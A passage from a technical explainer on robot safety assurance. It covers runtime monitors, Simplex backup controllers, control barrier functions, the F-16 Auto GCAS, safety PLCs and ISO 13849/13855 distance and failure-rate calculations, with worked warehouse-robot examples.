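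The position of the scanner can add to the problem. The published program compares the smallest laser reading, measured from the scanner, with 0.05 m. If the warehouse robot's scanner sat 10 cm behind its front edge, the robot would touch an obstacle directly ahead before the reading fell below the threshold. The agent would still satisfy everything the researchers proved about it, so somebody has to check separately that the rule it obeys is adequate for the machine.

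### A correct verdict on the events received

A correctly built runtime monitor is guaranteed to give a correct verdict on the events it receives, in the order it receives them. Cardoso and colleagues note that a monitor can base its verdict only on the executions it has observed. Whether the verdict is also correct for the robot depends on how well the events it receives match what the robot is doing.

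Some traffic may bypass the monitor. ROSMonitoring reroutes only the programs that an engineer lists in a configuration file, so a diagnostic tool that someone installs later and forgets to list can send a goal straight to the arm's server. A handheld remote control can also send commands directly to the motor controller. The monitor's verdicts are still correct for the messages it receives, but they don't cover the ones that bypass it. Engineers can reduce this risk by configuring the drives and the arm to accept commands only from the monitor.

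Messages can also arrive late. If a distance measurement takes 0.2 s to reach the monitor, a robot at full speed has moved 0.30 m closer to the person by then. When the monitor receives a reading of 1.45 m, the actual distance is 1.15 m, which is less than the 1.20 m the robot needs. The monitor should therefore check the age of each measurement and treat an old one as missing.

The effect of a lost message depends on which message it is. If the monitor misses the report that a drive has ended, it continues to treat the drive as active and rejects harmless arm movements. If it misses the acceptance of a drive, it treats the robot as parked and permits the arm to unfold. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) introduces additional verdicts for monitors that receive only some of the events. One of these means that the outcome is unknown and that the monitor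 will never detect a violation. After this verdict, the monitor can no longer raise an alarm under its rule, whatever the robot does, and the operator should be able to see that.

The sources of the events may be wrong too. If a scanner reports an occupied aisle as empty, because of a fault or because an attacker has forged its messages, the monitor correctly evaluates false data. A monitor that detects a violation may also not reveal the cause. Cardoso and colleagues agree with earlier work on drones that monitoring events at run time isn't enough to identify an attack, because faulty hardware or software can produce the same behaviour.

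Finally, a software monitor usually shares a processor, a kernel and a clock with the programs it checks. A planner that takes all the processor time slows the monitor, and a kernel panic stops both. If the computer sets its clock back one second during a drive, a monitor that uses this clock can wait 1.2 s for a missing heartbeat instead of 0.2 s, and the robot travels another 1.5 m. The Linux kernel documentation warns real-time programs against timing their cycles with the adjustable system clock for this reason. A clock that only runs forward avoids the jump, but if the processor stops, only a device outside the computer can still detect the missing heartbeat and brake.

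## Adding a backup controller that can take over

When a monitor blocks an unsafe speed command, the robot's wheels keep turning until the drives receive a better command, so something has to supply one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of mechanisms that do this, called run-time assurance. They pass on the main controller's commands while those commands are safe and replace or alter them when they are not.

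The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The main controller performs the machine's task. It can be a learned policy, a large planning program or a human pilot, and it doesn't need to be verified. The backup controller only has to keep the machine safe and is simple enough to verify. For the warehouse robot, it brakes in a straight line. The decision module chooses at fixed intervals which controller operates the drives.

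The safety argument depends on the backup controller and the decision module, so engineers can change the main controller, even retraining the robot's learned policy every week, without redoing the argument. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

### Recoverable states

The decision module has to switch while the backup can still help. A car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour still obeys the rule "don't hit the wall", but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that obey the rule now from recoverable states, in which the backup can keep the machine obeying it from now on.

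For the warehouse robot approaching a wall, the state consists of the distance d and the speed v. With braking of 1.5 m/s², the recoverable states are those with

d ≥ v²/(2 × 1.5) = v²/3.

Let S be the set of recoverable states, x the current state, u the command the main controller proposes, and T the time until the next decision. The switching rule is then:

- if every state the machine could reach within T under u lies in S, pass u on;
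- otherwise, apply the backup controller's command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this rule as a one-line formula that uses a single predicted state. The module has to look ahead because each command stays in force until the next decision.

A machine that starts in S never leaves it. If the module accepts a command, it has checked that the machine will still be in S at the next decision. If the module refuses, the machine stays in S because S contains only states that the backup can handle.

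### One decision, ten times a second

The warehouse robot drives towards the wall at 1.5 m/s, and its decision module runs every 0.1 s. In that time the main controller can accelerate by at most 1.0 m/s². In the worst case, the robot

- covers 1.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 1.0 × 0.1² = 0.155 m before the next decision,
- reaches 1.6 m/s, because the module doesn't rely on the main controller to respect the speed limit, and
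- needs another 1.6²/3 = 0.853 m to brake.

The backup must therefore take over by about 1.01 m from the wall.

Suppose the robot is 1.10 m away and the main controller requests full acceleration. The module predicts a distance of 0.945 m and a speed of 1.6 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 0.853 m, so the module passes the request on. At the next decision, the main controller requests full acceleration again. The module now predicts 0.780 m and 1.7 m/s, but stopping from that speed would take 0.963 m. The module rejects the request, the backup controller brakes, and the robot stops about 9 cm from the wall.

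These figures assume that the brakes act as soon as the backup takes over. The earlier stopping distance of 1.20 m included a delay of 0.3 s. With the same delay here, the robot would travel another 0.48 m at 1.6 m/s, so the backup would have to take over by about 1.49 m.

S has a formula in the wall example, but usually not for an arm with seven joints. In that case the module can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the machine reaches a known safe condition, such as standstill, without breaking a rule on the way. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, and that a simulation in discrete steps can miss a violation between them. For a humanoid, which can fall over while stopping, some researchers train a network to predict whether it can still stop.

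The simulation also lets engineers use an unverified backup. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

### Handing control back

After the stop, the main controller may send another request to accelerate towards the wall. The module predicts a distance of 8.7 cm and a speed of 0.1 m/s. The robot can stop from that speed within a few millimetres, so the module permits the request. The robot then creeps towards the wall in jerks, breaking no rule but doing no useful work.

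Hobbs and colleagues call a module "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the danger has passed. A latched module keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. For the warehouse robot, the condition could be a new path that leads away from the wall, or an operator's confirmation. Latching limits chatter, the rapid alternation between controllers that wears out actuators.

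### The same program on a slippery floor

If dust on the floor reduces the braking to 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 1.28 m to stop from 1.6 m/s, so the module would have to switch by about 1.44 m from the wall. It still uses 1.5 m/s² and switches at 1.01 m. The robot brakes as hard as the floor allows and hits the wall at about 0.92 m/s. The code and the proof are both correct, but the proof relies on a braking figure that no longer holds.

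If the scanner overestimates the distance to the wall by 5 cm on a good floor, the robot hits the wall at about 0.39 m/s, because a braking robot loses much of its speed in the last few centimetres. To allow for this error, the module has to subtract 5 cm from every reading. Allowing for the slippery floor, the scanner error and the 0.3 s brake delay together increases the switching distance to about 1.97 m, almost twice the original figure.

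Engineers could use the cautious values everywhere, but a robot that always assumes the slippery floor would stop about 0.43 m short of a wall when the floor has good grip. To get close to a shelf, it would have to slow down much earlier on every trip.

### A backup for a learned policy

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a real delivery robot. The delivery robot has the same top speed as the warehouse robot, 1.5 m/s, and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Its two backup controllers simply steer toward a point further along the path, one at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s.

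The group reduced unnecessary caution by computing the recoverable states separately for different ranges of path curvature. While driving, the decision module uses only the ranges that occur on the next stretch of path. The warehouse robot could do the same with dry and wet floors, provided that the type of floor ahead is known. The computation took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop, but it happens before the robot drives.

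The researchers made the main controller steer in the wrong direction so that the module would have to intervene. They varied how far ahead the module predicted the effect of a command.

| Test | Look-ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the same equations as the proof | 0.05 s | No violation in 4,000 runs; largest deviation 0.98 m |
| Real robot | 0.05 s | Violations with every choice of backup; largest deviation 11.44 m |
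| Real robot | 0.5 s | One backup: no violation in 86 interventions. Two backups: 3 violations in 43 interventions, up to 1.11 m |
| Real robot | 0.75 s | No violation in 70 interventions; largest deviation 0.68 m |

The proof requires a look-ahead of only one decision period, 0.05 s, which was enough in the simulation. It wasn't enough on the real robot, because the equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. The longer look-ahead compensates for these effects, but the researchers found its length by trial and error. They acknowledge this and propose including the missing effects when computing the recoverable states. Until then, the evidence for the real robot is mostly statistical, and even with a failure rate of a few per cent, 70 interventions could pass without a violation.

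The result for two backups is surprising because both had passed the same verification. The violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. A second verified controller gives the module more options, but it also adds a switch between controllers that can go wrong if the model is inaccurate.

The researchers then let a neural network drive the robot on an urban test track, after training the network to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot (behavioural cloning). With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the backup took over once per run on average, for 1.05 s at most. This shows that the module can guard a learned policy without constantly interrupting it. However, the policy rarely erred in these three runs, so they are weak evidence of how the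 module copes with a bad policy. The tests with reversed steering are better evidence of safety.

The module's checks took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most over 81,749 decisions, well within the 50 ms available. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one, and the researchers want to analyse the timing further.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex robot drives freely until about 1 m from the wall and then brakes as hard as it can, perhaps with a container on its arm. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the warehouse robot,

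h = d − v²/3,

which is the distance left over after a full stop. The filter requires that

ḣ ≥ −α·h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may use up its spare distance quickly while it has plenty, but only slowly when little is left, and not at all when h reaches zero.

To apply this to a command, let u be the acceleration. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so ḣ = −v − (2/3)·v·u. While the robot is moving, the inequality then becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

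u ≤ −1.5 + 1.5·α·(d − v²/3)/v.

The filter chooses the command closest to the request among those that satisfy this limit. Hobbs and colleagues write this as minimising (u − u_des)², where u_des is the requested command. With a single command, the filter takes the smaller of the request and the limit. With several, such as steering and joint movements, it has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

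The following table applies the filter with α = 2 per second to a robot that is moving at 1.5 m/s and requests an acceleration of 1.0 m/s². Each row is a separate case.

| Distance d | Spare distance h | Limit on u | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 m | 1.75 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 2.00 m | 1.25 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 1.75 m | 1.00 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
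| 1.50 m | 0.75 m | 0.0 m/s² | 0.0 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | 0.25 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0.00 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |

The filter starts to intervene at 2 m, about twice as far out as the Simplex switch, but at first it only reduces the acceleration. A larger α makes it intervene later and more sharply. The computer still updates the command every 0.1 s, but at full speed h falls by only about a fifth in that time.

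The inequality limits the command only if the rate of change of h contains the acceleration. The distance alone, h = d, doesn't work because its rate of change is −v. In the wall example, full braking satisfies the limit whenever h is not negative, so the filter always finds an answer. It may not find one if the robot also has to stay clear of a pallet truck behind it and brake gently because of its load. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, so a barrier filter doesn't necessarily remove the need for one.

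Researchers disagree about how smooth these filters are. Hobbs and colleagues write that barrier filters eliminate chatter. Jäger and colleagues cite chatter as a reason to prefer Simplex, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn the filter's constraint on and off. Both can be right, since a filter that responds smoothly to an exact state may still produce jerky commands when the measured state is noisy. Jäger and colleagues also warn that for some machines the optimisation problem is too hard to guarantee an answer in time.

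Like the switch, the barrier filter depends on the model, because the −1.5 in its limit is the assumed braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robust version in which the inequality must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If that range extends down to braking of 1.0 m/s², the filter can handle the dusty floor, but the guarantee doesn't cover an oil spill that allows only 0.5 m/s².

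### Several hazards and several backups

The warehouse robot also has an arm and a battery that can run down, and there are areas it must not enter. A single backup controller that responded to every problem by braking would be safe in many cases but would leave the robot idle in the warehouse.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the SOTER framework that runs on ROS and gives separate parts of a robot's software their own Simplex modules. The program that plans a route and the program that carries it out each have an advanced controller, a safe controller and a decision module. The researchers wrote the logic in P, a programming language for systems whose parts exchange messages without a common clock.

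In the first example, a simulated drone visits a series of points in a walled area. Its planner has no information about where the walls are. The decision module checks the next few waypoints of the plan, and if one is too close to a wall, the safe controller flies the drone back to the middle. Checking two waypoints ahead instead of one kept the drone further from the walls.

However, an engineer who adopts this design has to use the robot's speed and braking to calculate how many waypoints to check, because a fixed number may not cover the stopping distance. If the warehouse robot's waypoints were 0.5 m apart, checking the next two would cover at most 1.0 m, just short of the 1.01 m it needs to stop even on a good floor.

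In the second example, two simulated robots share a floor, and each has three monitors. If the battery is low, the robot drives to its charging station. If the plan would take it out of its area, it skips to the next destination. If both robots head for the same place, one of them waits. Two monitors can raise an alarm at once and call for different actions, so the researchers ranked the monitors, with collisions first, the boundary second and the battery third. They set this order by hand and leave a systematic method to future work. They report that the robots stayed safe in simulation but give no failure statistics, so the examples mainly show that the design works in principle.

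A ranking determines which backup acts first, but not whether its action is safe for the other parts of the robot. If the robot brakes hard while its arm is extended, the container may swing out of the footprint. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this with contracts, in which each component guarantees something about its own behaviour as long as the others stay within stated limits. The warehouse robot's arm controller could guarantee that the container stays within the footprint if the wheels never brake harder than 1.5 m/s². The wheel controller's backup would then have to respect that limit.

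### A system with a flight record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the F-16 fighter is a Simplex design whose main controller is a human pilot. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor called him three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reports two similar cases in Nevada, in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

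Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because one is older.

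This is strong evidence that a backup controller can work in real use. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities result from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The number of saves can't confirm the 98% figure, because it doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent.

The designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical for acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Pilots can turn it off, and it doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

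To decide when an intervention counts as unnecessary, researchers asked pilots in 1995 to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery isn't unnecessary if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have reacted.

Warehouse staff may respond as pilots do. If the robot brakes for every sheet of plastic film, someone will eventually bypass the module. The exceptions also limit the protection. If the module switches off near shelves so the robot can reach them, it doesn't protect a person standing there.

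### The remaining conditions

The claim that a machine is "provably safe" depends on a correct model, accurate measurements and a recoverable starting state. A person who steps out from behind a shelf 0.6 m ahead can put the machine in an unrecoverable state, even though the module made no mistake. To preserve the guarantee, the machine would have to treat every blind corner as if a person stood behind it and slow down to about 1.1 m/s, even if its brakes engaged instantly.

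The hazard also has to appear in the filter's state variables. A filter that uses only distance and speed will allow the movement that sets the leaking container down beside the heater. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give the example of a drone that can land accurately on a zone covered in burning debris.

Their system uses a language model to judge such situations. Because the model is slow, the planner keeps several recovery plans feasible, such as landing in a nearby field, until the model produces its answer. Similarly, the warehouse robot could keep the option of carrying the container to an empty area until the gripper opens. The mathematics of recoverable states can guarantee that both options stay available for a stated time, but not that the language model chooses the right one.

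Finally, the backup has to work wherever the robot might need it. Braking works when the robot is approaching a wall, but on a ramp the robot also needs a brake that holds, and beside the heater it should keep moving. A backup can also cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the navigation sensors failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks those sensors before it acts. The warehouse robot might tip over if it brakes at 1.5 m/s² with a heavy container raised high. If the backup brakes at only 1.0 m/s² for such loads, it has to take over at 1.44 m, as on the slippery floor.

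The decision module and the backup also have to be running. If the computer they share with the main controller fails, only separate hardware, such as a safety PLC, can still stop the drives.

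## Using a safety PLC to stop the machine

An ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that controls conveyors, presses and packing lines. It reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs, then repeats the cycle. If the transistor behind one output fails and stays on, the motor connected to it keeps turning even when the program tells it to stop, and the PLC may never detect the fault. A safety PLC runs the same cycle but also checks itself and its wiring for such faults.

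On the warehouse robot, the safety PLC receives far less information than the main computer. The PLC's inputs are the emergency-stop buttons, a certified laser scanner, a switch that closes when the arm is folded, and the measured wheel speed.

### How the controller checks itself

A safety PLC calculates each result twice and compares the two to catch a fault in the processor. Some models use two processors. Others repeat the calculation on one processor with the data encoded differently, so that a defective memory cell is unlikely to produce the same wrong result both times.

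Siemens' *PROFIsafe and PROFINET with ET 200SP and SIMATIC S7-1500* (2021), a training document for one family of safety PLCs, lists further checks. The processor regularly tests itself, checks that the parts of the program run in the right order and at the right time, and checks that the input and output modules are still responding. If it finds a fault, it brings the system to a safe state, for example by disabling the affected outputs.

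The input modules check for faults in the wiring. An emergency-stop button usually has two contacts that open together. If one sticks, the two signals differ, and the module reports a fault if they differ for longer than a set time. The module also sends short test pulses down each wire. If a pulse appears on the wrong wire, two wires are touching. Output modules test for a transistor that is stuck on by switching off too briefly for the motor to react and checking that the voltage drops.

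Programming is restricted too. In the Siemens system, engineers draw the safety program as a ladder diagram or as connected function blocks, with a limited set of operations and data types. The compiler checks the result and adds its own blocks for detecting and handling faults. A password protects the program, and an inspector can use a signature calculated from the program to confirm that the robot is running the approved version. These restrictions suit a program that only decides when to stop, because it rarely needs to change, but they would not suit a learned policy that changes every week.

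The same processor can also run an ordinary program, and the system protects the safety program's data from it. The engineer can still let the two programs exchange data, but then has to decide how the safety program may use an uncertified signal. A sensible rule for the warehouse robot is that the safety PLC may accept a lower speed limit from the navigation software but never a higher one.

Siemens (2024) warns that "fail-safe" means the controller processes the program correctly, and that the programmer remains responsible for the logic. Suppose an engineer writes "stop if both scanner zones report a person" instead of "stop if either does". When only one zone reports a person, the safety PLC will calculate the wrong condition twice, get matching results and let the robot keep driving.

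### Stop commands over an ordinary network

Sometimes a stop command has to cross a network, for example from an emergency-stop button on the warehouse wall to a moving robot. Certifying every switch and radio in between would be impractical. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe the usual solution, PROFIsafe, which treats the network as a "black channel" that may do anything to a message. The sender and the receiver do all the checking:

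- A checksum reveals that a message has changed on the way.
- A sequence number reveals that a message is missing, repeated or out of order.
- A watchdog timer runs out if no valid message arrives in time, and the receiver then stops the machine.

As with a software heartbeat, the sender transmits continuously, even when nothing is wrong, so the machine stops if someone unplugs the access point. The checksum protects only against accidental corruption, because an attacker who knows the method can calculate a valid one.

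Ding and colleagues measured 30 to 39 ms for a message over their wireless link and allowed up to 192 ms before the watchdog expired. A shorter limit would stop the machine sooner after a lost connection, but would also stop it whenever the radio was briefly busy. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot covers 0.29 m in 192 ms.

### From the light beam to the brake

A light curtain consists of two columns, one of which sends parallel infrared beams to the other. Its resolution is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects, so a curtain with 30 mm resolution can detect a hand. A safety laser scanner sweeps a single beam across a plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The engineer draws a protective field in that plane, and the scanner switches off its outputs when something enters the field. Both devices test themselves and signal "clear" with a voltage, so a cut cable has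 the same effect as a person in the way.

Ding and colleagues timed the complete chain from a light curtain to a humanoid robot. The last column below shows how far a person walking at 1.6 m/s travels during each stage of the chain at its slowest.

| Step | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | 0.02 m |
| Input module filters the signal | 4–10 ms | 0.02 m |
| Safety program runs | 15–40 ms | 0.06 m |
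| Command crosses the wireless network | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | 0.31 m |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | 0.03 m |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | 1.60 m |

They put the worst case at about 1.1 s, but the slowest steps add up to that only if the wireless message takes 39 ms. If it takes the full 192 ms that the watchdog allows, the total is about 1.27 s, and the person walks another 0.24 m. The larger total is the right one for placing the curtain, because the message can take that full 192 ms without raising an alarm.

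The warehouse robot carries its scanner, safety PLC and drives on board, so they need no radio link. The brakes must act within 300 ms of detection. The slowest input module and program in the table use 50 ms of this before the output switches, leaving 250 ms for the drive electronics and the brakes.

The program's cycle time also affects the result. Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023) gives an example in which the safety program takes 5 ms to run and starts every 10, 20 or 30 ms. A signal that arrives just after the program has read its inputs has to wait for the next start, so the response takes up to 15 ms in the fastest setting and 35 ms in the slowest. At full speed, the machine travels 3 cm in the extra 20 ms. But the fastest setting uses half of the processor's time, and if the cycle is shorter than the program's running time, the processor stops.

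### Three kinds of stop

The standard EN 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories:

| Stop category | What happens | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the drives ends immediately | Motors go slack and spring-loaded brakes close |
| 1 | The drives brake under control, then lose power | Motors slow the robot at 1.5 m/s², then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The drives brake under control and keep their power | Motors slow the robot and then hold it in place |

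Modern drives usually carry out a category 0 stop with a function called safe torque off. It blocks the signals that the power electronics need to turn the motor, so the motor can't produce torque. Because it doesn't brake the motor, a warehouse robot without mechanical brakes, slowed only by rolling resistance at 0.2 m/s², would coast 5.6 m from full speed. An arm without brakes would sink under its own weight. Safe torque off also leaves the voltage connected, so a technician still needs a main switch to disconnect it.

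A category 1 stop is gentler on the load, but it relies on the drive to brake, so the safety system has to check that the robot slows down. ManualsLib's *Safety application examples*, from a manual for safety PLCs, describes a system that stops a drive this way when someone presses an emergency stop or interrupts a light curtain, and checks that the drive stops within a preset time. If the warehouse robot's limit were 1.2 s and its drive didn't brake at all, the robot would travel 1.8 m before the monitor cut the power. A monitor that compares the speed with the expected braking curve throughout the stop would detect the failure much sooner.

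Safely limited speed is a function for machines that should keep moving. The drive or the safety PLC compares the measured speed with a limit and triggers a stop if the robot exceeds it. The motion controller has to keep the robot below the limit, and the safety function only responds when it fails to. If the limit is 0.3 m/s and a faulty planner accelerates at 1.0 m/s², the robot can reach 0.6 m/s during the 0.3 s before the brakes act. Distances calculated for 0.3 m/s would then be too short.

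### The quantities behind the grade

The grade of a safety function depends on its dangerous failures, those that would keep it from working when someone needed it. A scanner that goes dark and stops the robot has failed safely. ISO 13849-1, the most common of these standards, uses the following quantities:

- Category describes the structure and ranges from B and 1 to 4. (It has nothing to do with the stop categories.) Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and category 2 adds periodic tests. In category 3, one fault can't disable the function, which usually requires two channels. In category 4, undetected faults can't accumulate until the function fails.
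- Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. If they detect 99 out of 100, it is 99%.
- Mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is the average time until one channel fails dangerously.
- PFHD is the average frequency of dangerous failures of the whole function, per hour. The performance level (PL), from a to e, follows mainly from it.

The standard also requires measures against common-cause failures, which would disable both channels at once. Ding and colleagues explain that designers earn points for these measures and need at least 65.

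For a part that wears out with use, such as a contactor (a heavy-duty relay that switches a motor's power), MTTFD depends on how often the part operates. If B10D is the number of operations after which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations per year, then

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1·n).

Frequent stops wear out the parts that stop the machine. A contactor with a B10D of one million that switches 20 times an hour, day and night, performs 175,200 operations a year and has an MTTFD of 57 years. If the robot stops three times as often, the contactor's MTTFD drops to 19 years.

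A single untested channel with an MTTFD of 57 years fails dangerously about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which corresponds to PL c. PL d requires less than 10⁻⁶ and PL e less than 10⁻⁷. Designers reach these levels by adding a second channel and testing frequently, so that the safety function is lost only if the second channel fails before a test exposes the fault in the first.

Another standard, IEC 62061, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The highest level for machinery, SIL 3, requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the same limit as PL e.

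### An emergency stop, calculated

Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design that shows how the figures combine. Someone presses an emergency-stop button, a safety PLC evaluates the signal, and two contactors cut the motor's power in a stop of category 0. Both the button and the contactors have category 4 structures with a diagnostic coverage of at least 99%. The function fails if any one of the three subsystems fails, so their frequencies add up:

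| Subsystem | PFHD by ISO 13849-1 | PFHD by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Button and its wiring | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Safety PLC | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The PLC's share is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor and its safety messages, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. The total calculated by ISO 13849-1 is well below the limit for PL e and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years, of continuous running.

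The figure is a failure rate during the parts' service life, not a prediction of how long a contactor will last. In a fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night, it corresponds to about one dangerous failure every 15 years. Such a failure could injure someone only if the emergency stop were needed before anybody noticed it.

The two standards give different failure rates for the same hardware. IEC 62061 gives a rate five times higher for the contactors and almost eight times lower for the button, and its total corresponds to about 9,200 years. Both totals support the top grade, but a difference this large suggests that the number is more useful for sorting designs into classes than for predicting failures.

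The result also applies only to these particular parts, as Ding and colleagues stress. If the warehouse robot used a laser scanner with a PFHD of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ (an illustrative figure) instead of the button, the total would rise to 1.06 × 10⁻⁷. The grade would fall to PL d, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would have about one dangerous failure a year. The scanner would account for 94% of the total, so a better PLC would hardly reduce it.

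### What the calculation leaves out

PFHD mainly covers random hardware failures, such as a transistor that burns out or a contact that welds shut. It has no term for human mistakes. The standards require reviews, tests and documentation to prevent mistakes, but these don't change the PFHD.

If an engineer enters a speed limit of 1.5 m/s for an aisle where the robot can stop in time only from 0.5 m/s or less, the safety PLC will very reliably enforce the wrong limit. Similarly, a laser scanner mounted 35 cm above the floor may never have malfunctioned and still miss a person who is lying down, because its beam passes over them. According to DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, the current standard allows a height of at most 20 cm for a field that only has to detect whole-body access, or 30 cm if a risk assessment shows that this is sufficient.

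The safety PLC has no function for the leaking container because nobody specified one. Siemens' programming guideline recommends writing each module's specification from the requirements of the risk assessment, so a hazard missing from the assessment will usually be missing from the program. Similarly, PLCnext's *Additional application examples* states that using a ready-made program block for emergency stops doesn't by itself achieve the required grade. The block has no fixed grade because its classification depends on the application.

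The PL e grade applies to a complete safety function, and the controller is only the middle part of that function. A buyer who is offered a "PL e controller" should therefore ask the supplier for a list of the safety functions, with the sensor, response time and limit value of each.

### How far away the light curtain must stand

A light curtain next to a blade detects a hand perfectly and protects nobody. The standard ISO 13855 specifies the distance. In its older and still familiar form, the formula is

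S = K·T + C,

where S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the time from the interruption of the curtain until the danger has ended, and C the distance a hand can reach through before the curtain responds. For a fine curtain with resolution d in millimetres, C = 8(d − 14).

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers its containers to a fixed lift behind a light curtain. The lift stands still 0.3 s after an interruption, and the curtain has a resolution of 30 mm. With K = 1600 mm/s, the distance is

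S = 1600 × 0.3 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 480 + 128 = 608 mm.

The standard assumes 2000 mm/s for a reaching arm, so using 1600 mm/s, a walking speed, needs justification. According to Drives and Controls' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), engineers first calculate the distance with 2000 mm/s. They may switch to 1600 mm/s only if the result exceeds 500 mm, and the new distance must still be at least 500 mm. Here the first calculation gives 728 mm, so the 608 mm calculated with 1600 mm/s is permissible.

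This form of the equation dates from the 2010 edition. ISO (2024) lists that edition as withdrawn and a third edition as published in November 2024. The new formula, as given in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

S = K·T + DDS + Z.

DDS replaces C. According to DGUV, it is the largest of three distances: how far someone can reach through, over or under the field. Z covers supplements for the application, such as measurement error or weakening brakes. The 608 mm therefore remains correct only if reaching through gives the largest distance and no supplement applies. The old term for C, 8(d − 14), also seems to fit the new edition, since DGUV gives 12(d − 40) + 208 mm for resolutions from 40 to 55 mm, and the two formulas are equal at 40 mm.

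An existing installation may fail the new check. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that a person could easily reach under a protective field with a hand or arm, and that engineers must now calculate this reach. If a gap under the lift's curtain allowed a reach of 850 mm, the distance would need to be 1,330 mm, more than twice the old result.

The sensor's resolution can matter more than its speed. DGUV worked through examples for a camera system that monitors a three-dimensional zone around a robot, using the same 480 mm for K·T. It then added 50 mm for uncertainty in the person's position, plus the size of the smallest detectable object.

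| Smallest detectable object | Assumed reach | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm (forearm and hand) | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1,580 mm |

A system that detects 55 mm instead of 70 mm needs almost half a metre less space. To save as much space by reacting faster, the machine would have to respond 0.3 s sooner, which would mean responding instantly.

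The distances in ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) apply to people aged 14 or over and don't account for running, jumping or falling. The standard also doesn't cover hazards from emissions such as heat, fumes and gases, so a correctly placed scanner provides no protection from the leaking container.

### When the machine approaches the person

The warehouse robot carries its scanner with it, and both the robot and the person may be moving. The 2024 edition adds a term for the movement of the hazard. Drives and Controls prints it as

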